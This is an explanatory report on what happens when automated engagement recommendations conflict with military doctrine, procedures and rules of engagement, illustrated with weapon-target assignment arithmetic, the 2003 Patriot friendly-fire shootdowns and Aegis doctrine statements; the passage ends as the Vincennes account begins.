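# When AI engagement recommendations conflict with military doctrine, concepts of operations and standard procedures

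## Written military guidance and where a machine recommendation meets it

Armed forces use software to help people decide what to attack, with which weapon and in what order. These decision-support systems inform or recommend, while a person formally decides. An engagement recommendation may be a proposal to fire or hold fire, a choice of target or weapon, or a whole plan of attack. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed mostly American systems. The uses that officials and companies had in mind for them included selecting artillery targets, pairing weapons with targets and drafting courses of action (candidate plans for a mission).

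The people who receive AI engagement recommendations have trained on written guidance, and sometimes a recommendation conflicts with it. What they are allowed to do then depends a good deal on which document the recommendation contradicts, because some documents are orders and others allow a commander to depart from them on judgement alone.

### The layers of guidance

Doctrine is the most general layer, a force's published principles for how it fights. In the United States, the Joint Staff publishes doctrine for operations that involve more than one service, and each service publishes its own. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) says joint doctrine provides "fundamental principles that guide the employment of joint forces toward common objectives". It carries authority but is not an order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home*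 page says it has had the status of official advice since January 2019, and adds that "the judgment of the commander is paramount in all situations". The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) separates doctrine from policy, which directs and assigns tasks, and doctrinal terms may not conflict with law, regulation or policy. A commander who follows a machine's recommendation against doctrine may therefore have to explain the decision, but has not disobeyed anyone merely by departing from doctrine.

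*From Strategy to Orders* (Vestner, 2023), a study of how AI affects the instruments of military planning, borrows a definition of doctrine as "institutionalized beliefs about what works in war". A recommender also embodies a belief about what works, but its builders arrived at that belief in a different way, which helps explain why its recommendations can conflict with doctrine.

Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are the more detailed written methods units use to carry out doctrine. The services issue most of them in their own manuals, and joint publications include them only where they add clarity or fill a gap. Some are more binding than others. In American usage, a technique is a way of doing a task that leaves room for choice, while a procedure is a set sequence of steps.

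A standard operating procedure (SOP) is narrower still. It sets out the steps one unit follows for a recurring task, such as the checks a missile crew makes on a radar contact before firing. The commander issues it, expects the unit to follow it as written, and can replace it in an afternoon.

A concept of operations (CONOPS) is written for a particular plan and lasts as long as that plan does. *Operational Terms*, the US Army's manual of official definitions, defines the joint version as a statement of "what the joint force commander intends to accomplish and how it will be done". Under the Army's own, firmer definition, the statement "directs the manner in which subordinate units cooperate" and sets the sequence of their actions. Subordinates therefore treat it as part of their orders. People who buy and build equipment also use the term for a description of how a system's users should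 employ it, and a recommendation can conflict with either kind of CONOPS.

Rules of engagement (ROE) say when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. They are binding orders, which sets them apart from the other four, together called written guidance here. Vestner describes them as a mixture of military, political and legal requirements that military lawyers usually draft. They may be a standing directive or part of the order for one operation, and they grant permissions as well as set limits. Separate directives on targeting or on a particular weapon can tighten them further. Many soldiers never see the full text and carry a card with a simplified version.

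These documents go out of date at very different rates. A full revision of a US joint publication now takes a nominal 300 days, including 90 to write the draft and 60 for the services and commands to comment on it. That total excludes the assessment of the old text, which comes first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also allow a 100-day change for limited corrections and an urgent change for problems such as a hazard to personnel. An urgent change still takes about six weeks to reach signature if every step takes its full allowance: seven working days to accept the request, two weeks to draft the text, three working days for comment and ten more working days to convene a meeting that settles it.

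More time passes between editions of a doctrine publication than it takes to write one. The US Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) replaced an edition that was nearly five years old. *Chief of Armor's Hatch*, a column by the head of the US Army's armour branch, described a plan to publish a new scout platoon manual by summer 2026, replacing one from 2019. Drones have made that pace hard to justify, and the US Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* describes a move away from a "traditional years-long process" for its tactics, techniques and procedures.

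In March 2017, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) still listed a secret instruction from June 2005 as the standing rules of engagement (ROE) for US forces. But commanders add rules for each operation, so the rules a crew works under can change overnight even when the standing rules have stayed the same for a decade.

### One radar track and five objections

Suppose a surface-to-air missile crew may fire only at aircraft that it has positively identified as hostile, a status that air defenders call "weapons tight". The radar shows a track, meaning the running record of one object in the air. Nobody has identified it. It is flying fast towards the airfield that the battery protects, and the software recommends engaging it. The crew might object on any of these grounds:

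| Layer | Objection | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| ROE | The track is unidentified, so the crew has no authority to fire | The authority that issued the rules, or its delegate |
| CONOPS | The plan leaves aircraft to friendly fighters and saves this battery's missiles for ballistic missiles | The commander whose plan it is |
| SOP | The crew has not yet sent an electronic identification query or called its headquarters | The unit's commander |
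| TTPs | The track lies in an air corridor, a route reserved for friendly aircraft, and the usual method is to check for that before treating speed and heading as hostile | The crew or its commander, where the method is a technique and not a fixed procedure |
| Doctrine | Air defence has to protect friendly aircraft as well as the airfield | The commander on the spot, with reasons |

Only the first objection is decisive on its own. Someone nearby could outweigh the others with better reasons, if there is time to find that person.

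Even the ROE objection has a gap, because American rules preserve a unit's right to defend itself against an attack or a demonstrated intent to attack. If the software recommends engagement because the track looks like a missile in its final dive, the issue becomes whether the evidence supports that reading rather than whether the crew has permission to fire, and the crew needs to know what the recommendation is based on. A high threat score is not a combat identification, which the joint definition reproduced by the US Army describes as an accurate characterisation of an object "sufficient to support an engagement decision". Speed and heading alone may fall well short of that.

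The crew in the example also has an option between firing and doing nothing. It could "commit" against the track, which in the joint vocabulary means assigning a missile unit to prepare for an engagement before anyone has authorised it, while it finishes its checks. This would break no rule, but a real crew may not have time for it. Vestner warns that staff who lack the time to assess a recommendation, or cannot tell how the system reached it, may act on it anyway, so that the recommendation in effect becomes an order. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt, makes this more likely.

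### How a recommender ranks its options

Software needs a score to recommend one plan over another. A simple air-defence recommender first gives each track a number for how much harm it would do if it got through. It then estimates the chance of a kill for every pairing of weapon and track, and rules out pairings that geometry or range makes impossible. Finally, it compares ways of assigning weapons to tracks and displays the one with the best score.

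Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. In its standard form the aim is to

minimise Σ_j V_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij)

where

- j runs over the threats, and Σ_j means "add up over all threats";
- V_j is the value of threat j, meaning the harm expected if it survives;
- i runs over the types of weapon available, and Π_i means "multiply together over all types";
- p_ij is the probability that one weapon of type i destroys threat j, so that 1 − p_ij is the probability that the threat survives that shot;
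- x_ij is the number of weapons of type i fired at threat j. It must be a whole number, zero or more, and the total for each type cannot exceed the stock.

The product gives the chance that a threat survives everything fired at it. Multiplying by V_j gives the expected harm from that threat, and the sum adds this up across the whole raid.

In a made-up case, a unit has two identical interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a kill, and faces two incoming threats with values of 10 and 8. Its SOP is to fire two interceptors at the most dangerous threat. That threat then survives with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the other is untouched, so the expected remaining threat value is 10 × 0.09 + 8 = 8.9. Firing one interceptor at each threat leaves 10 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.3 = 5.4, so software that minimizes this value will recommend splitting the shots. A second shot at the top threat removes only 2.1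 points, because the first has probably already destroyed it, while a first shot at the other threat removes 5.6.

The SOP may still be right, for reasons that the arithmetic helps to pin down.

The values assigned to the threats may be wrong. With these kill probabilities, doubling up on the top threat becomes the better plan once its value exceeds about 26.7 (the other threat's value, 8, divided by 0.3). If the first missile might carry a chemical warhead and the second is aimed at an empty runway, values of 10 and 8 describe the problem badly, and the SOP reflects a better understanding of it. Probasco and colleagues class weapon-target assignment among the narrow models that rest on physics, in contrast to campaign models that lean on statistical inference. That description fits the kill probabilities, p_ij, which engineers can estimate from test firings, but the threat values, V_j, are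 judgements about what matters and cannot be measured by testing.

The formula also leaves out later attacks. It gives no value to a missile left in the launcher, so an extra shot with any chance of a hit always improves the score. Without other limits, a recommender built this way will empty the magazine. In the example, firing one interceptor at the top threat and keeping the other leaves 11 points instead of 5.4. Keeping it is the better plan if it is likely to save more than 5.6 points in the next raid. The two-shot SOP can also be the better choice if another battery will get a chance at the second threat a minute later, because the crew can leave that threat to it.

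Multiplying 0.3 by 0.3 assumes that the second interceptor's chance of missing doesn't depend on whether the first one misses. If both missiles steer by the same faulty track, they will probably both miss, and the SOP would leave more than 8.9. But splitting the shots can also make the missiles depend on each other, for instance when one radar has to guide them to two places at once. If that lowered each kill probability from 0.7 to below about 0.51, one shot at each target would leave more than 8.9, and the SOP would be better.

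There are ten billion ways to assign each of ten different interceptors to one of ten threats. Programs that must produce a plan within seconds often use approximate methods, so the plan on the screen may not be the best one even by the program's own scoring.

### Five ways the two come apart

Sometimes the software and the guidance have different objectives. The two-shot SOP leaves a 9 per cent chance that the top threat gets through, against 30 per cent if the crew splits its shots. The SOP makes sense if the priority is to protect one ship or one city, whereas the software's formula makes sense if the aim is to minimise total damage. Neither is a mistake, so better sensors or faster processors won't resolve the conflict, and someone with authority has to decide which aim takes priority.

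Recommendations can also conflict with guidance when the software was never given a constraint, which the US Army defines as a restriction from a higher command that dictates an action or inaction. "Do not fire at unidentified tracks" is an example. In the formula, a constraint sets x_ij to zero for every weapon, which removes the option regardless of its score. Vestner suggests that ROE could supply limits for engineers to program into a system, such as a geographical zone, a list of permitted tasks or a time check. If nobody has entered these limits, or if the rules have changed since they were entered, the machine will keep recommending forbidden plans that score well.

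Stale or wrong data can produce a conflict even when the aims and limits match. Suppose the threat valued at 8 is actually a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, the device that answers identification queries. Its correct threat value is zero. Two shots at the real threat would leave 0.9 points of danger, while the recommended split leaves 3 and has a 70 per cent chance of killing the friendly crew. The recommendation is terrible because the input was wrong, even though the optimisation itself has no errors. An SOP that requires one more identification check guards against bad inputs, which is often why it was written.

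In other cases the guidance no longer fits the situation. Firing two missiles at every target is reasonable when raids consist of one or two aircraft and the magazine is full. Against forty cheap drones, the same rule uses eighty missiles and can exhaust the magazine. A system that recommends fewer missiles per target may be the first sign that the SOP is out of date. Forces tend to write doctrine from past experience, so some mismatch is unavoidable.

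Finally, engineers may have updated the software after the guidance came out. For example, an SOP might tell crews to engage small drones with guns because the old software never paired missiles with them. If a new version does, crews will get recommendations that the SOP requires them to reject, even though neither the enemy nor the SOP has changed. Joint doctrine is prone to this problem because the Joint Chiefs of Staff base it on "extant capabilities", meaning equipment and methods that already exist, although the 2025 process allows chapters on emerging practice. An update can also cause harm without a visible conflict. If an SOP lets crews act on alerts marked "high confidence" and a new version applies that label more freely, crews can follow both the recommendation and the SOP but make worse shots.

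Whether the crew should follow the recommendation or the written guidance depends partly on why they conflict. A missing constraint or a false input is a reason to reject the recommendation. Outdated guidance is a reason to take the recommendation seriously, though the crew still has to ask for permission if the outdated text is a rule of engagement. A commander has to decide between clashing aims, and someone has to find out what changed if the conflict comes from an update. All five causes can look identical on the screen. The crew sees "engage" beside a track that it should leave alone under its procedure, and has to guess why.

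### Hand-written rules and learned systems

How easily anyone can find that reason depends on how the software got its behaviour. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems back to the 1970s, when early ones relied on complex decision trees to which developers gradually added expert knowledge. Such systems are rule-based, meaning that people wrote down what the system should do in each circumstance. Machine learning has since shifted the work from writing rules to training on data, and a learned system gets its behaviour from examples or simulated experience.

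With a rule-based system, an investigator can in principle find the rule that produced a recommendation, compare it with the SOP and see where they differ. Reviewers can also make this comparison before the system reaches a unit. Such a system typically fails in a case that the rule's author did not foresee, and it will handle that case the same way every time until someone edits the program.

A learned system has no such line. Its behaviour depends on many numerical settings that training adjusted together, so people discover a conflict with guidance mostly by testing, and the results hold only for conditions like those of the test. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model trained to recognise flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, which might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They call this a context shift and note that operators cannot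 always see when performance has dropped. An aircraft classifier trained on one region's air traffic could fail in the same way in another, and would then pass wrong identifications to the system that ranks targets. Retraining can fix this, and Wood and colleagues consider the ability to retrain in changing conditions an advantage of learned systems. But retraining may also change the software in many small ways at once, while the SOP still describes the previous version.

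A single product often combines hand-written rules with learned models. The assignment formula is a hand-written rule, but the identities, values and kill probabilities that go into it may come from learned models. A crew that disputes a recommendation may therefore be disagreeing with the formula or with its inputs. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type of military AI does not automatically apply to another, and lessons from accidents call for the same caution. Accidents involving older rule-based systems can teach a lot about how people behave when what a screen shows conflicts with a procedure, because people have not changed much, but they are a weaker guide to how a learned system will fail.

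## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot, a ground-based system for destroying aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. They were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and all three airmen aboard were killed. Patriot was rule-based, meaning that engineers had written the criteria it used to sort radar tracks into aircraft and missiles. Its written guidance had changed because the Army had reversed its position on how much of the firing decision to leave to the software.

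### From forbidden to default

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, but an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. The difference matters most when a crew hesitates, because inaction prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but allows one in automatic mode.

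Operators could also abort a missile in flight, but in automatic mode they could not influence the engagement logic while it ran. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes automatic mode as "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". A separate setting determined who labelled each track friendly, unknown or hostile. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the operator did this in the manual setting and the software did it in the automatic one, judging from the track's speed, location, electronic emissions and reply to an identification query.

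John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little at that altitude could be mistaken for a warhead. Patriot had to work in lower, more crowded air, where Hawley and colleagues found the logic too "brittle" to handle ambiguous cases reliably. Some in the Army still wanted automatic to be the normal mode, but when the first units received Patriot in January 1984, the accompanying guidance was not to use it.

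In 1988 the Army began upgrading Patriot to hit a new target, short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve every step. Crews in the 1991 Gulf War switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none, and the Army came home "very full of itself", as Hawley puts it. Hawley wrote a working paper in 1992 on the risks of relying on automatic mode, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. By 2002, Army guidance that CSET quotes had made automatic engagement the default. The stated reason for ballistic missiles was that operators had very little time to decide.

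The two instructions conflict less than they appear to. Hawley's early objection concerned aircraft and the 2002 reasoning concerned ballistic missiles, so each made sense for its own target. But the crew relied on the software to distinguish the two, so a policy of "automatic for missiles" protected a friendly pilot only if the software did not mistake the aircraft for a missile.

The Army had evidence that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its users, reports that a series of operational tests had exposed the problem. Software upgrades did not fully fix it, and no one addressed it in operator training, the TTPs or the units' SOPs. Crews went to Iraq with guidance suited to a more reliable classifier than the one they had.

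### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003 (early on 23 March in Kuwait), two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet. The fullest public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the Royal Air Force (RAF) inquiry.

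The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. Patriot recognised such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to identification queries. Engineers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, so the criteria were very broad, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

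An identification friend or foe (IFF) system is meant to prevent this kind of mistake by sending a coded query to an aircraft's transponder. The battery queried ZG710 and got no answer. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power. Some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any query during its mission. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, which the battery had not loaded. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the missing codes would have made no difference if the whole transponder had lost power.

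The crew had little other information. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that, with that picture, the crew would more likely have recognised ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

It is uncertain how long the crew had to decide. The RAF board estimated about one minute and Hawley less than ten seconds, though the two figures may cover different parts of the sequence. Either way, the crew fired sooner than it might have. Instructors taught Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The board concluded that a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified ZG710 once its flight path changed.

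The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004). It found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) agreed that the battery had followed its self-defence rules, but told Parliament that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.

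In the Tornado case, the recommendation and the guidance agreed, and both were wrong. Their agreement was weak evidence that the shot was right because both depended on the software's label for the target. The ROE permitted fire at an anti-radiation missile, and the crew believed it faced one only because the software had classified the target that way. Under firing doctrine, the crew was then supposed to trust the software. Checking a recommendation against this kind of guidance can show whether a shot is permitted, but not whether the software has mislabelled a Tornado as a missile.

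To find that out, the Patriot crew needed evidence from another source, but every other source had failed or was missing. The airspace plan did not help either. ZG710 flew at the published speed and height for a return to Ali Al Salem, but its route might have been different if the people who wrote the procedures had allowed for the positions of Patriot batteries and the range of their missiles. There was also a procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the aircraft's crew could have used it only if they knew about the failure.

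### The F/A-18

After the Tornado, commanders improvised a safeguard. They told batteries to put their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks that they wanted a "second look" before any engagement. The weakness of the arrangement shows up when the two settings are laid side by side. Once the software has classified a track as a hostile ballistic missile, this is what follows:

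| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | No launch until an operator authorises one |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch, unless an operator stops it |

When the system is in automatic mode and a hostile track is already on the screen, bringing a launcher to ready amounts to an order to fire, whereas in semi-automatic mode it is only a preparation.

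By 2 April, a Patriot battalion had moved up to the Karbala Gap, on the approach to Baghdad, where intelligence officers had predicted attacks by missiles with chemical warheads. Its soldiers had reason to doubt their screens. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television report by a journalist who had travelled with the battalion, says that false missile tracks appeared repeatedly in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and yelled at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters that they had come close to shooting down a Navy F-18. A Patriot battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but an internal Army report found that nobody had shared this with the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

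Just after midnight, two F/A-18s were returning to their carrier from a bombing mission. The following sequence of events is pieced together from several accounts.

1. An E-3 early-warning aircraft tracked the jets and reported them as friendly. Patriot held them as unknown and did not link its own tracks to the E-3's, according to CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations.
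2. One Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to the battalion's command post, which also designated the track as a missile. This comes from a Central Command summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).
3. A second battery, closer to the front, detected what it took to be the same missile and decided that it and the unit it was defending were the target.
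4. At the command post, the tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
5. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired within seconds. The shot destroyed one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley believes that the director was only trying to prepare for an engagement and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The director seems to have wanted something close to a "commit" order, which readies a unit without authorising it to fire. Patriot had no such intermediate state in the configuration that the new procedure had created. Only standby kept the batteries from firing, and the order took them out of standby.

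The F/A-18 shootdown involved a conflict between a new procedure and the system's mode. The launchers were on standby, as the procedure required, and the system was in automatic mode, which guidance had made the default. Someone who checked either one alone would have seen nothing wrong, but the combination was dangerous, and the soldiers had been working with it for only about ten days.

According to Central Command's summary, as reported by The Washington Post, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, which would rule out a misunderstanding. CNA and Riggs both support Hawley on this point, saying that the order was to change the launchers' status and that an automatic engagement followed.

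Accounts also differ on what the software had detected. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track. The interceptor switched on its seeker where the missile should have been and found the F/A-18. CNA says that Patriot misclassified the jet itself. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, describes a mechanism that partly reconciles the two accounts. When Patriot radars stood near each other and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false ballistic trajectories, or "ghost tracks". In that case, the radars following the jet would have created a separate, false missile track.

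If Ding is right, the matching reports from several units were very weak evidence that the missile was real. The Central Command summary found that these reports had made operators at both batteries and the command post "increasingly confident" that it was. But ghost tracks came from several radars following one aircraft, so a report from a second radar could not rule out a ghost track, and the operators were treating related errors as independent evidence.

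Riggs's sources said that the operators could have pressed a button to call up extra data on the track, which would have shown whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. No one had checked before the launch. About 100 miles to the south, a different battery's screen also showed the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. That battery had orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. The next day, the forward battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but its commanders chose not to because they no longer trusted the system.

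These last accounts rest on unnamed Army sources. If they are accurate, they describe the clearest overrides of the campaign, and the officers in the south disregarded a direct order as well as the machine's recommendation. Their battery was 100 miles further back, so they had more time to look than the forward crew did.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the campaign. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent by Hawley's count. Ding counts 12 engagements and a rate of 25 per cent, apparently by including a third incident, in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot fired on the battery, causing no casualties.

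Patriot worked as the Army wanted against missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged.

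A made-up error rate shows why that ratio matters. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, about four false missiles would appear alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screens would be friendly aircraft. With one mistake in 1,000 sorties, there would be 41 false missiles, or 82 per cent of the total. A crew that trusted every missile symbol would then be wrong about most of them, even though the software handled 99.9 per cent of flights correctly. The true rate is not public, but Riggs reported that hundreds of false missile tracks appeared during the war.

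The board reached a similar diagnosis without the calculation. Patriot's largely automatic protocol, and the training to trust it, suited heavy missile attacks, in which most of what a crew sees is hostile, but were "a poor match" for Iraq. Guidance can go out of date in this way when the mix of traffic changes but the software does not, so no software update would reveal the problem.

The board also complained that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and members were "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix. Another complaint was that the air defence systems shared far less data than people tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The board wanted safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator involvement in running a Patriot battery. Greater human control has its own risks, as the US Navy found in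 1988 when the crew of a ship with the similar Aegis system shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

### Drills, judgement and blame

In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley did not think inattentive soldiers were the main problem. The Army's own board of inquiry had criticised Patriot training for "rote drills". Hawley explained that units taught air battles much as they taught equipment setup, by repeating a routine until the crew could perform it, and that evaluators then certified crews who performed it well.

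The software handled ordinary cases and the operators were there for the unusual ones, but they had practised mainly the ordinary ones. Hawley calls their skills "brittle" in the same sense as the algorithms. Army personnel practices made the problem worse by putting inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army lessons-learned briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

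Hawley concludes that the crews showed automation bias, which psychologists have also studied in experiments, and that the Army had in effect taught it to them. Hawley had warned about much of this in 1992 and so is hardly a neutral observer, but the Army's inquiry and the Defense Science Board criticised many of the same things.

Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, since poor IFF left them very little time or information to overrule the software. Ding puts more weight on how the Army bought Patriot. Contractors built to fixed requirements, and users tried the system only near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. Testers had identified the risk that Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the risk remained in the software and training did not cover it. Hawley criticizes procurement in much the same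 way, so the two differ mainly over what training could have achieved. Ding's doubts fit the crew that shot down the Tornado, which had almost no other information with which to check the label on its screen. They fit the F/A-18 case less well, because useful information was available and officers at another battery used it.

Individual blame centered on the tactical director. An Army board recommended that the director receive a formal reprimand from a general for failing to terminate the engagement, reasoning that there was enough evidence to do so after the missile launch. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias. Hawley thought the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. A Central Command spokeswoman said in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted", and the pilot's father, a former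 combat pilot, did not want any.

CNA is more critical of the operator, who had not been monitoring the available information, including the report that the aircraft were friendly, and did not examine the track before giving the order. Those were real lapses, but the Army board singled out a different one, the failure to abort the missiles in flight. To abort them, the director would have had to realise that an order to get ready had launched them, then discover within seconds that the target was false. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so it is hard to be sure what the director could have seen in that time. The public evidence favours Hawley's argument about the reprimand, but that argument does not fully justify how the command post handled the track.

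### What changed afterwards

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, acted first. After the second shootdown, it withdrew their authority to engage anything without specific permission from its controllers, even in self-defence. This protected pilots but put the troops under Patriot's cover at greater risk. A ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can obtain permission, so the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", in Hawley's words. There were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so that risk was never tested. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

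The British mostly changed their own aircraft and procedures. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggers a cockpit warning.

The US Army's lessons-learned briefing recommended operating Patriot manually and avoiding batteries that fight on their own. Even after the F/A-18 shootdown, some units kept using standby to prevent automatic launches. Engineers eventually gave them a substitute, Weapon Safe, which stops the system from firing until an operator explicitly consents to engage a particular track (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). That consent no longer depends on a launcher's status, so readying the system and firing it are separate acts again.

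A later Army manual, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, also changed the guidance on modes. To reduce fratricide, it lets crews engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. They can use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. This restores the caution of 1984 for aircraft and keeps something close to the 2002 default for missiles. The division is sensible, but it depends on the software classifying the target correctly. In 2003 Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile where the F/A-18 was flying, so the manual-only rule would not have applied to either engagement.

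To add oversight, the Army tried moving the firing decision from the two soldiers in a battery's control van to a larger team at the battalion command post. It tested the idea in 2006 together with new software meant to correct the faults of 2003. Hawley, whose team observed the test, reported that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". The unit had finished its training before the test without reaching the required level of performance, which made it hard to tell how much the new arrangement had helped.

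Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system is not always right. Instructors now include incidents like those of 2003 in training and show trainees how to query the system about its classifications. But the courses did not get much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they had mastered the job. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School ran a demonstration course built around expert coaching and difficult cases, with good results. The Army let units buy the extra training equipment but did little about the teaching method, which Hawley's team thought mattered more. As of 2017, operational tests of Patriot software were still producing errors like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met a situation they had never seen in training.

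## Aegis and the downing of Iran Air Flight 655

The US Navy, like the Army with Patriot, had to decide how much of the firing decision to leave to software in Aegis, the radar, computer and missile system on its cruisers and destroyers. Aegis divides that decision more finely than Patriot's two modes do. Officers load it with sets of if-then conditions, which the Navy also calls "doctrine". The shared name is confusing because a commander may depart from published doctrine with reasons, while an Aegis doctrine statement is a rule written by people that the computer applies to every track that fits until someone switches it off.

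### Conditions loaded into the ship

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe five types of statement:

| Type | What the computer does | What it leaves to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Sends an identification query to each track in a set area | Making sense of the reply, or of silence |
| Identification | Labels a track friendly, unknown or hostile from its location, speed, course and IFF reply | Checking the label and deciding what to do about it |
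| Drop-track | Removes tracks that look false, such as weather clutter, from the display | Choosing the criteria beforehand |
| Auto SM (for Standard Missile) | Picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew | The decision to fire, and the firing |
| Auto-Special | Fires at tracks that meet the conditions | Stopping the engagement |

Auto SM and Auto-Special differ in the same way as Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. Ships on peacetime missions require an operator's permission before firing, which *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) calls standard operating procedure. Drop-track's mistakes may be the hardest to catch, even though the function seems routine, because nobody can question a track that is no longer on the screen.

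To see what happens when an officer writes one of these statements, suppose a captain says: "Warn me early about anything that might be attacking us from the coast, and leave the airliners alone." The computer cannot test for "attacking" or "airliner", so the officer picks things that radar and IFF can measure:

> If an air track is within 25 nautical miles, closing, below 15,000 feet and faster than 300 knots, and has given no friendly military reply to an IFF query, label it "assumed enemy".

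Each condition is sensible, but many airliners meet all of them shortly after take-off. Exempting aircraft in civilian air corridors could also exempt attackers. In the Persian Gulf in 1988, those corridors covered at least half the navigable water, and Iraqi warplanes had followed them on the way to attack ships. Exempting climbing aircraft would protect departing airliners but not those coming in to land.

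The rule also leaves out facts that the sensors don't measure, such as a late departure or a gunfight near the airport. The captain wanted an early warning, but the rule produces a label that doesn't convey that purpose, and other people who see "assumed enemy" on the screen may take it as a reason to shoot.

### Seven minutes on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their own opinions to it, and they disagreed on some points.

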